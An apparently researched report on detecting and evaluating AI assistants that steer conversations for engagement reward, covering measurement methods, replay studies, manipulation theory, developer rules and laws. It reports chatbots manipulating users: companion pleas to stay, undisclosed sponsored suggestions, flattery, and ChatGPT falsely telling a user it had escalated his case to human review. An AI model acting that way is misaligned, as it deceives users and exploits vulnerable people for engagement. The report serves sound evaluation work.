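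Hardy and colleagues also ran experiments on a chatbot they had entered in the Alexa Prize. They randomly varied whether it made a statement, asked a question or did both. Replacing questions with statements made users' messages 23% longer on average, and users took more initiative. In these experiments, longer messages were a sign that users were leading. Other researchers have used message length as a reward for chatbots. If users write more after an update, an investigator can't assume that the new model is steering them.

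### A procedure for detecting steering

These problems suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Label the subject and the emotional tone of every message.
2. Record who introduced each change, the user or the assistant.
3. Compare the number of changes with the number to expect without steering.
4. Check whether conversations move toward subjects and tones that earn more reward.
5. Check whether users follow, and whether the assistant tries again after they decline.

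*Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) labels subjects with a program that estimates the probability that each message belongs to each of a set of topics. The paper marks a shift when the probability of the opening topic drops by more than 5%. This low threshold catches small changes but probably also flags many that a reader would not notice. Tone needs a separate label, since an assistant can become more intimate or alarming without changing the subject.

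To record who introduced a change, the labeler has to consider the user's messages and the assistant's replies separately. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) does this by having Claude Opus 4.1 score each message after reading everything before it. Claude scores every message several times, which shows how consistent its scores are but not whether they are correct.

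Reading the whole conversation matters because a subject may have come up an hour earlier. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used a model to label 391,562 messages from 19 people and, to make this practical, gave it only the three preceding messages as context for each one. With so little context, an assistant that returned to something the user had mentioned ten messages earlier would seem to have introduced it.

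A comparison is necessary because people wander off the subject on their own. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) asked developers to state what they wanted from each conversation with a language model. Only 38.5% of conversations kept to that intention throughout, and about a quarter departed from it in the first message, before the model had replied. The model may have caused some of the later departures, but counting every departure as steering would overestimate how often it occurs.

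Evidence of steering also depends on who raises a topic first. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Because the chatbot was following the user's lead, this doesn't show that it steered the conversation toward romance. To look for steering, an investigator would start with conversations in which the user had not mentioned romance, count how often the chatbot raised it, and see what the user did next.

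### Checking the reward and the user's response

A developer can score replies with and without a personal question, much as OpenAI compared rewards for replies with and without creature words.

Outsiders need a substitute for the developer's reward. Karnam and colleagues offered donors an extra dollar for the list of replies they had rated, and such lists could show which subjects earn good ratings. Companies' published reward models are another option. The investigator should rank the possible subjects by reward before checking which ones the conversations moved to, because it is easy to explain afterward why any subject might be popular. If an assistant leads people from tax to cooking as often as to their feelings, and only talk of feelings earns more reward, then reward is a poor explanation for the steering.

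Even if an assistant steered conversations toward the topics that earn reward, that would be only circumstantial evidence that it learned to do so from reward. It could have learned to ask personal questions from human conversations in its pretraining data, and users could happen to like them.

It is hard to measure how often users follow an assistant's suggestions. Karnam and colleagues needed a message from the user after each suggestion, so they had to leave out the last reply in every conversation. This excluded users who declined a suggestion by leaving, such as someone who closes the app when asked about coping. The average conversation had six turns, so about one reply in six had no response to label. If many of those replies ended with suggestions, users followed a smaller share than the figures imply.

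After a user declines to discuss a subject, the investigator can count how often the assistant raises it again within, say, ten turns, and should compare that rate with the rate in conversations that reached the same point without the subject having come up. An assistant that asks once how the user is coping and then returns to deductions has a different habit from one that asks again after every answer, even if both discuss the user's marriage equally often.

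Steering toward a longer exchange needs its own measure. In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) counted how many replies an assistant took to fully answer the original question, using a language model to judge this after every reply. Four ordinary models averaged 1.0 to 1.1 replies for general requests and school math problems, so an assistant that regularly needed three for similar questions would stand out. But the count stops once the question is answered, so the tax assistant, which gives the right line and then asks how the user is coping, would get a perfect score of 1. An investigator should therefore also count the turns after the answer, excluding those that the user starts with a new question.

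### Comparing models, from weakest to strongest

The weakest comparison is between conversations before and after an update. In March 2026, MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reported that users were noticing more replies that teased further information, and linked this to the release of GPT-5.4. Nobody had counted these replies. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.3 Instant that month, so even an accurate count across all ChatGPT conversations would not have shown which model was responsible.

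A before-and-after comparison is more informative if it tracks the user and the assistant separately. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from 30% to about 60% after mid-2024, while the share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT as human stayed between 20% and 30%. This suggests that ChatGPT's behavior changed more than its users' behavior, but it can't show whether reward caused the change.

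Replaying real conversations with another model gives stronger evidence, because the user's words stay the same. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. For each user message, it gives a new model the original conversation up to that point and scores the model's reply. It then discards that reply and continues with the original conversation. This avoids a problem that counterfactual bots would have with conversations, where a user's recorded message could follow a reply the user never saw.

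Their results also show that comparing a new model's replies with the logged ones can exaggerate its improvement. In the original excerpts, 67.0% of the chatbots' replies showed relational behavior, such as expressing romantic affection. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, the figure was 36.0%. They had expected a drop, because they had chosen the excerpts for their harmful replies, and a fresh reply to the same message would often be milder. Without the second run, a new model that behaved like GPT-4o would have seemed to cut the behavior almost in half. GPT-5.4 scored 11.1%, a large improvement on either figure, but it is fairer to measure that improvement from 36.0%.

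The amount of conversation the model sees also affects the result. Adding 100 earlier messages raised relational behavior by about 6 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. A replay that starts with the user's last question may therefore miss a habit that appears only in long conversations. But a long excerpt contains the first assistant's replies, which can lead the second model in the same direction. To test who would have brought up the user's stress, an investigator should start the replay just before it first came up.

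Researchers usually replay conversations through a programming interface, but most people use an app, which may add hidden instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) therefore compares the two. In either case, a replay shows only what the model would say next, so it can reveal a learned shift but not whether the user would have followed it.

The strongest design is still a live experiment like Meta's test with hearts, which randomly assigns users to versions that differ only in the reward. Random assignment balances what people wanted to talk about across the versions, and users can respond freely to the assistant. Only a developer can run this test on a popular assistant, but outsiders could use replays to find suspicious habits and then ask the developer to test those.

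### A worked example

Suppose a company trains two versions of an assistant, one with a reward based on user reactions and one without. It randomly assigns users to the two versions and examines 5,000 turns from each. The version trained with the reward brings up personal feelings unprompted in 4.0% of turns, and the other does so in 1.5%.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the company divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the company repeated the test:

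z = (0.040 − 0.015) / √(0.040 × 0.960 / 5,000 + 0.015 × 0.985 / 5,000) ≈ 7.7

A value of 7.7 would usually rule out chance as a likely explanation, since the usual threshold is about 2, but this calculation wrongly treats turns from the same person as independent. Someone who often writes about a divorce will give the assistant many occasions to mention feelings, and a few such people in one group could produce much of the gap.

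If each user contributes m turns and the correlation between turns from the same user is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 users per version, 50 turns each, and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 5.9 and z falls to 7.7 / √5.9, or about 3.2, which is still good evidence. With 20 users per version, 250 turns each, and the same ρ, the factor is 25.9 and z falls to about 1.5, so chance could easily explain the difference between 4.0% and 1.5%.

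Recruiting more users helps much more than collecting more turns from each. Logs from a few heavy users can contain hundreds of thousands of messages and still provide little evidence about people in general.

Moore and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly resampling participants and conversations from their data and recalculating the result each time to see how much it varied. They estimated that letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer lowered relational behavior by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from zero to 4.3 points. They did not count that as a reliable difference, even though they had scored thousands of replies.

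### Correcting for labeling errors

A language model that labels steering will miss some cases and flag others wrongly. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it finds, and its specificity is the share of other turns that it correctly leaves alone. If an investigator knows both, the true rate is approximately

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

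Suppose the labeler flags 18% of turns, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90. The formula gives a true steering rate of 0.08 / 0.65, or about 12%. Out of 1,000 turns, about 123 contain steering, and the labeler flags 92 of them. It also wrongly flags 88 of the other 877, so almost half of the 180 flagged turns are mistakes.

This correction can't be applied to Karnam and colleagues' 18.3% because they published only a single accuracy of 75% across three categories, which could come from many combinations of missed cases and false positives.

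For rare behavior, specificity matters most. A labeler with a specificity of 0.90 would flag about 10% of turns even if an assistant never steered, so it could not have produced the rates of 4.0% and 1.5% in the worked example. If its specificity were 0.99 and its sensitivity 0.75, the corrected rates would be about 4.1% and 0.7%. The version trained on user reactions would then introduce personal feelings six times as often as the other version, compared with less than three times as often before correction. z would not change, because the correction multiplies the difference and its standard error by the same factor.

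This correction depends on an accurate estimate of specificity. If the true value were 0.985, every case flagged in the version without the reward could be a false alarm. At a specificity of 0.99, a hand-labeled sample of 262 turns would contain only two or three false alarms, too few to distinguish 0.99 from 0.985. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* avoided this problem for its most sensitive labels by having researchers check every flagged message. They confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages that their model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts. Manual checking removes false alarms but does not recover cases that the model missed.

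The formula also assumes that the labeler makes the same mistakes with both versions. A labeler might mistake warmth for a personal question. It would then flag more turns from the warmer version even if neither version steered. The investigator should check a sample of the labels from each version.

### What users want and what assistants remember

In ordinary logs, people choose both the subject and the assistant. Someone who wants to talk about a divorce may prefer a warm model, so that model's conversations will contain more about feelings even if the model never brings them up. Comparing only conversations that open with similar requests helps, but when two people ask the same tax question, one may also want to be asked how she is.

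Memory can also create a false appearance of steering. Suppose a user told the assistant about her marriage last week, and it asks about her husband when she returns with a tax question. The assistant seems to have introduced the subject if an investigator reads only the second conversation, but her full history shows that she raised it first. She may still not have wanted the reminder, so the investigator should record both who first raised the subject and who brought it up again.

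Memory also complicates a replay. A second model without the first one's memories can't ask about the husband, and an investigator might mistake this difference for an effect of training. Both models need the same memories, but exported conversations may not show which ones the assistant was using.

### Simulated users who stay too long

Simulated users let researchers follow a conversation beyond the next reply without needing private conversations, but the language models that play them are too cooperative. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict when a real person would give up in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They took 735 WildChat conversations that had each ended after eight turns and asked a model after each turn whether the user would continue or leave.

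GPT-5.4 predicted the user's departure in only 26% of the conversations, and it named the right turn in 3.9%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, named the right turn in 10.7%. Picking one of the eight turns at random would have been right 12.5% of the time.

The researchers then edited a smaller model's internal states to make it behave more like a user and less like an assistant. At the highest setting, it predicted that the user would leave in 67% of conversations, up from 48%. Its predictions of when users would leave barely improved at any setting, and at the highest one it often predicted that they would leave after the first turn. A simulator can therefore match how often real users leave without capturing why they leave.

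This bias would make a test of steering overstate how far the assistant can move a conversation. A simulated tax-form user would probably answer the question about coping, because cooperative models answer questions, while a real user might ignore it or close the app. The test might also make steering seem more rewarding than it is, since simulated users don't leave in annoyance. Researchers can check for this bias by comparing how often simulated and real users follow the same suggestions.

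### Private conversations

The conversations that would show steering best are often the hardest to share. Moore and colleagues used software to remove identifying details, then had eight people check the excerpts. They could reliably anonymize only short excerpts, so they did not release the longer conversations in which chatbots behaved worse. Karnam and colleagues will delete their donated histories within three years of finishing the research, which protects the donors but will prevent anyone from applying a better definition of steering to the same conversations later.

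Developers have far more conversations and can study them without publishing any. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has warned that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, according to an article from Santa Clara University. An outside researcher could partly guard against this by giving the company a fixed set of labels and comparisons in advance and asking it to publish the results whatever they are.

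### Reading one transcript closely

Adler also tried a method that requires only one willing user. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. With Brooks's permission, Adler analyzed more than a million words of transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

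A close reader can check an assistant's claims against facts outside the conversation, which a program that labels only the text cannot do. When Brooks realized what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation for human review at OpenAI. Adler asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that ChatGPT had been so insistent that he had begun to doubt his own knowledge of the system.

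Adler also applied automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique. The agreement figure comes from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Both labels measure flattery and agreement, so the results are evidence of sycophancy, but they don't show whether ChatGPT or Brooks was choosing the conversation's direction.

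A reader could use the same transcript to look for steering. ChatGPT urged Brooks to contact the US National Security Agency about security vulnerabilities and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. For each subject, the reader could find the first mention and see what Brooks had asked for just before it. If ChatGPT had raised the subject, the reader could give the conversation up to that point to the original model again and to several others, and count how often each one raised it.

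Brooks made a rough comparison of this kind when he used another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which helped him break free of the delusion. But Gemini had not written the earlier weeks of conversation, and he may have been asking it different questions by then.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. Adler attributes such cases to product design, the model's tendencies, the way some people talk to it, and the support that companies provide. Brooks's transcript alone can't separate these causes, because it covers only one user and includes no conversation with a version of ChatGPT trained on a different reward.

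## How steering differs from legitimate redirection

Labels and replays can show who changed the subject of a conversation, but not whether changing it was wrong. Good assistants lead conversations too. In each of these seven cases, the assistant does something the user did not ask for:

- Crisis line: while asking for help with a cover letter, a user mentions that she has been thinking about killing herself, and the assistant gives her the number of a crisis line.
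- Tutor: a pupil starts talking about football halfway through an exercise on fractions, and the tutoring program brings him back to it.
- Clarifying question: the tax assistant asks which country the freelance income came from.
- Next step: after naming the right line on the form, it offers to work out whether the user also has to pay tax in advance each quarter.
- Break reminder: after three hours of role-play, a message suggests stopping for a while.
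- Sponsored suggestion: someone asks which color of light helps people sleep, and the answer recommends a lamp whose maker paid for the mention.
- Plea: a companion answers a goodbye by saying how lonely it will be.

Most people would approve of the first five and object to the plea. Their view of the lamp might depend on whether the assistant disclosed the payment. Philosophers have tried to say what makes an influence manipulative, and a good account should explain these reactions.

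### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. They count an influence as hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, calls their account especially influential.

If an assistant does not disclose that a recommendation is paid for, the user takes it for neutral advice and has no reason to discount it. Opportunities to give such advice are common. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), chatbots from outside suppliers run on more than 10,000 websites, and developers train language models to rank the site owner's instructions above the customer's.

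The account explains the plea less well, because the companion openly asks the user to stay. The encyclopedia raises the same objection about nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people usually notice and still call manipulative. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. On that view, a companion that talks about loneliness because longer chats earned reward might count as manipulative, since the user can't see the reward.

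Users can't see the reward behind legitimate redirection either, such as when an assistant suggests a crisis line. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, but they doubt that any one of these matters in every context. For conversations, a workable standard is that users should be able to tell what the assistant is leading them to do and who benefits. Suggesting a crisis line meets this standard because users can see what the line is for without understanding reinforcement learning.

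### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting: beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulation is an attempt to move a lever away from what the influencer considers ideal for that person. Moving it toward that ideal is a kind of counseling, even when it works through feelings.

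In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill fears losing her job, and Jack reminds her of this so that her anxiety will make her give in. He says nothing false, but her job has no bearing on the decision. An assistant that brought up the stress of tax season to keep a user talking would do something similar. Raising the crisis line is different, because the danger to the user matters more than her cover letter.

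The plea also seems to fit, since guilt about closing an app is out of proportion. But Noggle's account depends on the influencer's own view of the ideal. Someone who sulks because they sincerely believe they deserve more attention may be selfish, but they are not manipulating anyone. A language model may have no view about how guilty a user ought to feel, in which case its pleas would not be manipulative, however well they worked. Using the developer's view instead doesn't always help, because a developer who rewards long conversations may never have read the resulting pleas.

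Two later accounts described in the encyclopedia are easier to apply to AI. One is Noggle's 2025 proposal that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In cases of pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgment. A user makes this mistake when they have decided to go to bed but stay because an AI companion sounds hurt.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Training can easily reward this kind of influence. If continued conversation earns reward, an assistant's question about how the user is coping scores the same whether the user answers out of a need to talk or because it would feel rude not to. The people who chose the reward could be negligent in Klenk's sense without wanting to keep anyone online.

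### Four marks of manipulation by AI

Carroll and colleagues wanted an account that covers systems whose designers never meant to manipulate anyone. They describe four features that a definition might include:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the system acts as though it were planning how its behavior will affect some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
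- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

An incentive alone is weak evidence of steering, because a system may never learn to act on it. A companion chatbot can also plead with users without an incentive if it is imitating lovers in novels.

To test for intent, researchers could change what a behavior achieves and see whether the system adapts. For example, a developer could retrain an AI companion in a setting where pleading no longer prolonged conversations. The companion should then plead less if it had been pleading to prolong them, but it would probably continue if it had been imitating novels.

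Judging harm is hard because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The tax-form user may lose an hour's sleep by discussing her marriage, or she may make a decision she had been avoiding. People's moods and preferences also change on their own, and not all changes are bad.

Some researchers avoid this problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a program that chooses math exercises to help students learn. Such a program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't do so. Students can also consent to this influence, as an adult might by asking a tutor to keep them on task.

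### Harmful process and harmful outcome

Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmful processes from harmful outcomes in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They argue that manipulation always involves a harmful process because it undermines a person's ability to reason. Whether the outcome is also harmful depends on whether the manipulation works and whether the change is bad for the person. On this view, an AI companion that begs a user to stay has done something wrong even if the user is unaffected and logs off.

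Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, measured the process of manipulation and its outcomes separately. For the process, the researchers counted how often the model used manipulative cues. For outcomes, they compared changes in participants' beliefs and behavior with changes in people who had read information cards instead. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed.

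A company therefore can't determine how many users stayed online because of pleas just by counting the pleas. Long conversations also don't show that users were happy to stay, since the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people talking through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The DeepMind studies provide less evidence about learned steering because the researchers gave the model a hidden goal in its instructions.

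### Five practical questions

These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any redirection:

1. Whose aim does it serve?
2. Is it open, so that the user can easily tell what it is for?
3. Would the user endorse it on reflection?
4. Does the assistant stop when the user declines?
5. Would the assistant still do it if it earned no extra reward?

The table gives typical answers to the first four.

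| Case | Whose aim? | Open? | Endorsed on reflection? | Stops when declined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | The user's safety | Yes | Usually | Not always |
| Tutor | The pupil's, parents' or school's | Yes | Often, but perhaps later | Not always |
| Clarifying question | The user's | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the answer may be less certain |
| Next step | The user's, if it is relevant | Yes | If it proves useful | Yes |
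| Break reminder | The user's long-term interest | Yes | Varies | Until the next reminder |
| Sponsored suggestion | The seller's | Only if disclosed | Sometimes | It should |
| Plea | The company's | The request is, but not its purpose | Rarely | Often not |

Researchers can ask users what they would endorse. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. A developer could ask the tax-form user beforehand whether she welcomes personal questions, and the next day whether she was glad to get one. Neither answer is conclusive. Beforehand, she can't fully anticipate the conversation, and afterward, she may approve of it because it changed what she values.

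People also decline in many ways. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) classifies how users push back against an AI, with separate categories for refusing a suggestion, telling the AI to drop a tone or framing, and expressing discomfort. A user who writes "this is getting a bit personal" has declined about as clearly as one who writes "no", but a test that checks only for refusals would miss it.

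The first four questions help to judge whether a redirection is legitimate, while the fifth asks whether the assistant learned it from reward. Even if a developer answered the fifth by retraining the assistant without the reward gap, the answer would not show whether the redirection was legitimate. An assistant might offer to check quarterly payments only because users rewarded such offers, but the offer could still save them a fine. It might give out crisis lines only because its developer rewarded that, which would be no reason to stop. Conversely, a companion whose written instructions told it to plead would keep pleading without any reward.

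### When the answers conflict

Suppose the user with the cover letter says she doesn't want a crisis line and asks the assistant to get on with the letter. Her refusal is a reason to drop the subject, but her safety may be a reason to raise it again. The assistant can partly do both by helping with the letter, saying plainly that it is still worried, and, if she mentions suicide again, repeating where she can get help.

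An assistant's duty to protect a user can justify persistence, but not by every means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that manipulation is usually wrong to some degree but can be justified to prevent a great harm. Even then, an honest method would be better if available. An assistant that falsely claimed to have called for help would leave the user worse informed in an emergency. ChatGPT made a similar false claim when it told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his conversation for human review.

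The exception for safety is also easy to abuse. A companion could present a plea to stay as concern by telling a user who says goodnight that it is worried about them being alone. Two useful checks are whether the user had said anything that suggested danger, and whether the assistant directs them to help outside the app, such as a crisis line, or urges them to stay in it.

The tutor's case involves a different conflict, between what the pupil wants now and what he wants to achieve. An adult who asked for strict supervision has consented to it and should be able to withdraw that consent. A child whose school chose the program never agreed, so the program's defenders have to rely on his interests and on the authority of his parents and teachers. They would also need to show that the exercise helps him learn and doesn't just keep him using the program.

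### The case for assistants that lead

An assistant that only answers questions can serve people badly. A first-time freelancer can't ask about quarterly tax payments if she has never heard of them. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, treats manipulativeness as the vice of influencing others too much. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, for example by failing to offer helpful advice or letting a guest drive home drunk. A developer who trained an assistant never to make unrequested remarks would risk giving it this opposite vice.

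Engagement is also often a sign of value. People tend to return to tools that help them, so return visits are some evidence of quality. Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by its engagement ranking slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, although they liked the political tweets it chose less. Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT users take up some of its suggestions, and presumably many of those are useful.

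This is a good argument against treating every follow-up as steering, but it doesn't show that training on engagement will teach an assistant which follow-ups help, because a useful offer and a teaser can both get a reply. The researcher Michal Luria, quoted in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, compares the follow-up action after each prompt to infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a reader reaches the bottom of a feed. The comparison fits an assistant that adds an offer to every answer much better than one that mentions quarterly payments only to people who may owe them. An investigator could therefore check whether offers become rarer when the first answer already covers everything the user needs.

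### What users notice and what they like

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 19 to 29 about what they consider manipulative. Each participant read 11 scenarios based on real incidents, with two possible replies to each. One reply contained a "dark pattern", a manipulative or deceptive tactic, and the other answered the same request without it. Without revealing this at first, the researchers asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive and which reply the participant preferred.

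In one scenario, a user asks which color of light to use in the evening, and the assistant adds product recommendations with prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed this. Only 19 noticed padding in an overlong answer to a coding question, and 17 noticed exaggerated flattery. Participants were better at spotting a sales pitch than at spotting tactics that resemble thoroughness or good manners. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also reports that users often interpret manipulative dialogue as ordinary helpfulness.

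The overall recognition rate is uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognized the manipulative reply in 310 of 374 comparisons (83%), but also that the average participant recognized about 7.5 of 11 (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the tactic. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of how many people had recognized flattery, with 17 in one part and 25 in another.

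People who recognized the manipulation still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases (18%). Of those who recognized the tactic, 8 of 25 preferred the flattery, but only 1 of 31 preferred the product recommendations. Some participants found the manipulative replies comforting, entertaining or convenient, and one described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

People might not endorse these preferences on reflection. In another scenario, an assistant praises a user for stopping their medication. One participant found this heart-warming at first, then read a more careful reply and felt deceived. In an ordinary chat, the user sees no second reply to prompt such doubts, so a developer collecting ratings would have recorded the first reaction.

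In one scenario, the assistant suddenly asks something personal, much like the tax assistant's question about coping. Some participants felt it was prying. One said the question crossed a line but thought a personal question could be a fun twist when chatting for entertainment. Whether people welcome such a question may therefore depend on why they started the conversation, and an average rating across all conversations would hide that difference.

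The study is small, and many participants studied computing or related subjects. They judged written scenarios side by side, which probably made the tactics easier to notice than they would be in a real conversation. The study is better evidence of how users reason about these tactics than of how often the public would notice or accept them.

### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The prohibition covers psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasizing some viewpoints. It suits a model that is pursuing a goal, but it is less clear how it applies to a habit such as ending replies with a personal question, which a model could learn from ratings without having an agenda in any ordinary sense.

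Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on the user's own judgment. Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake, but it may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. The constitution also suggests a test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test could catch an undisclosed sales pitch, but it would work less well for a habit that the model sincerely explains as care. The models trained by Williams and colleagues explained their behavior this way in their private reasoning.

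Both documents state the companies' aims. Whether a model meets those aims depends on its training, so a published rule against steering is weak evidence that a model does not steer.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break and state that it is not human at least every three hours. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, as well as regular reminders to users of all ages that they are not talking to a person.

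These laws require some redirections. As enacted, neither prohibits a companion from pleading with an adult who wants to leave. New York's definition of an AI companion mentions unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond answering the user, which would describe the question about coping. But the definition also requires an ongoing simulated relationship, and it determines which products the law covers without banning the questions.

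In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that address pleas more directly. Providers of emotional companionship would have to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers more products but sets a high threshold for harm. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, it prohibits "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". An unwanted hour-long conversation about someone's marriage would probably not meet that threshold, even if an assistant had learned to start it for reward. An AI companion that kept a suicidal teenager from seeking help would be much more likely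 to meet it.

The article also covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which raises the question of whether a habit nobody designed can be purposeful. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, argues that a system can have the relevant intent without reasoning as a human does, if its behavior shows a systematic pattern of manipulation to bring about an outcome rather than an occasional accident. On that reading, a company could not defend a learned habit simply by showing that no employee had asked for it.

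Training records would make such a pattern easier to prove, but the California and New York laws do not require companies to disclose which replies they reward. From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis lines, but these reports will not show whether training also rewarded their AI companions for keeping users in the chat.
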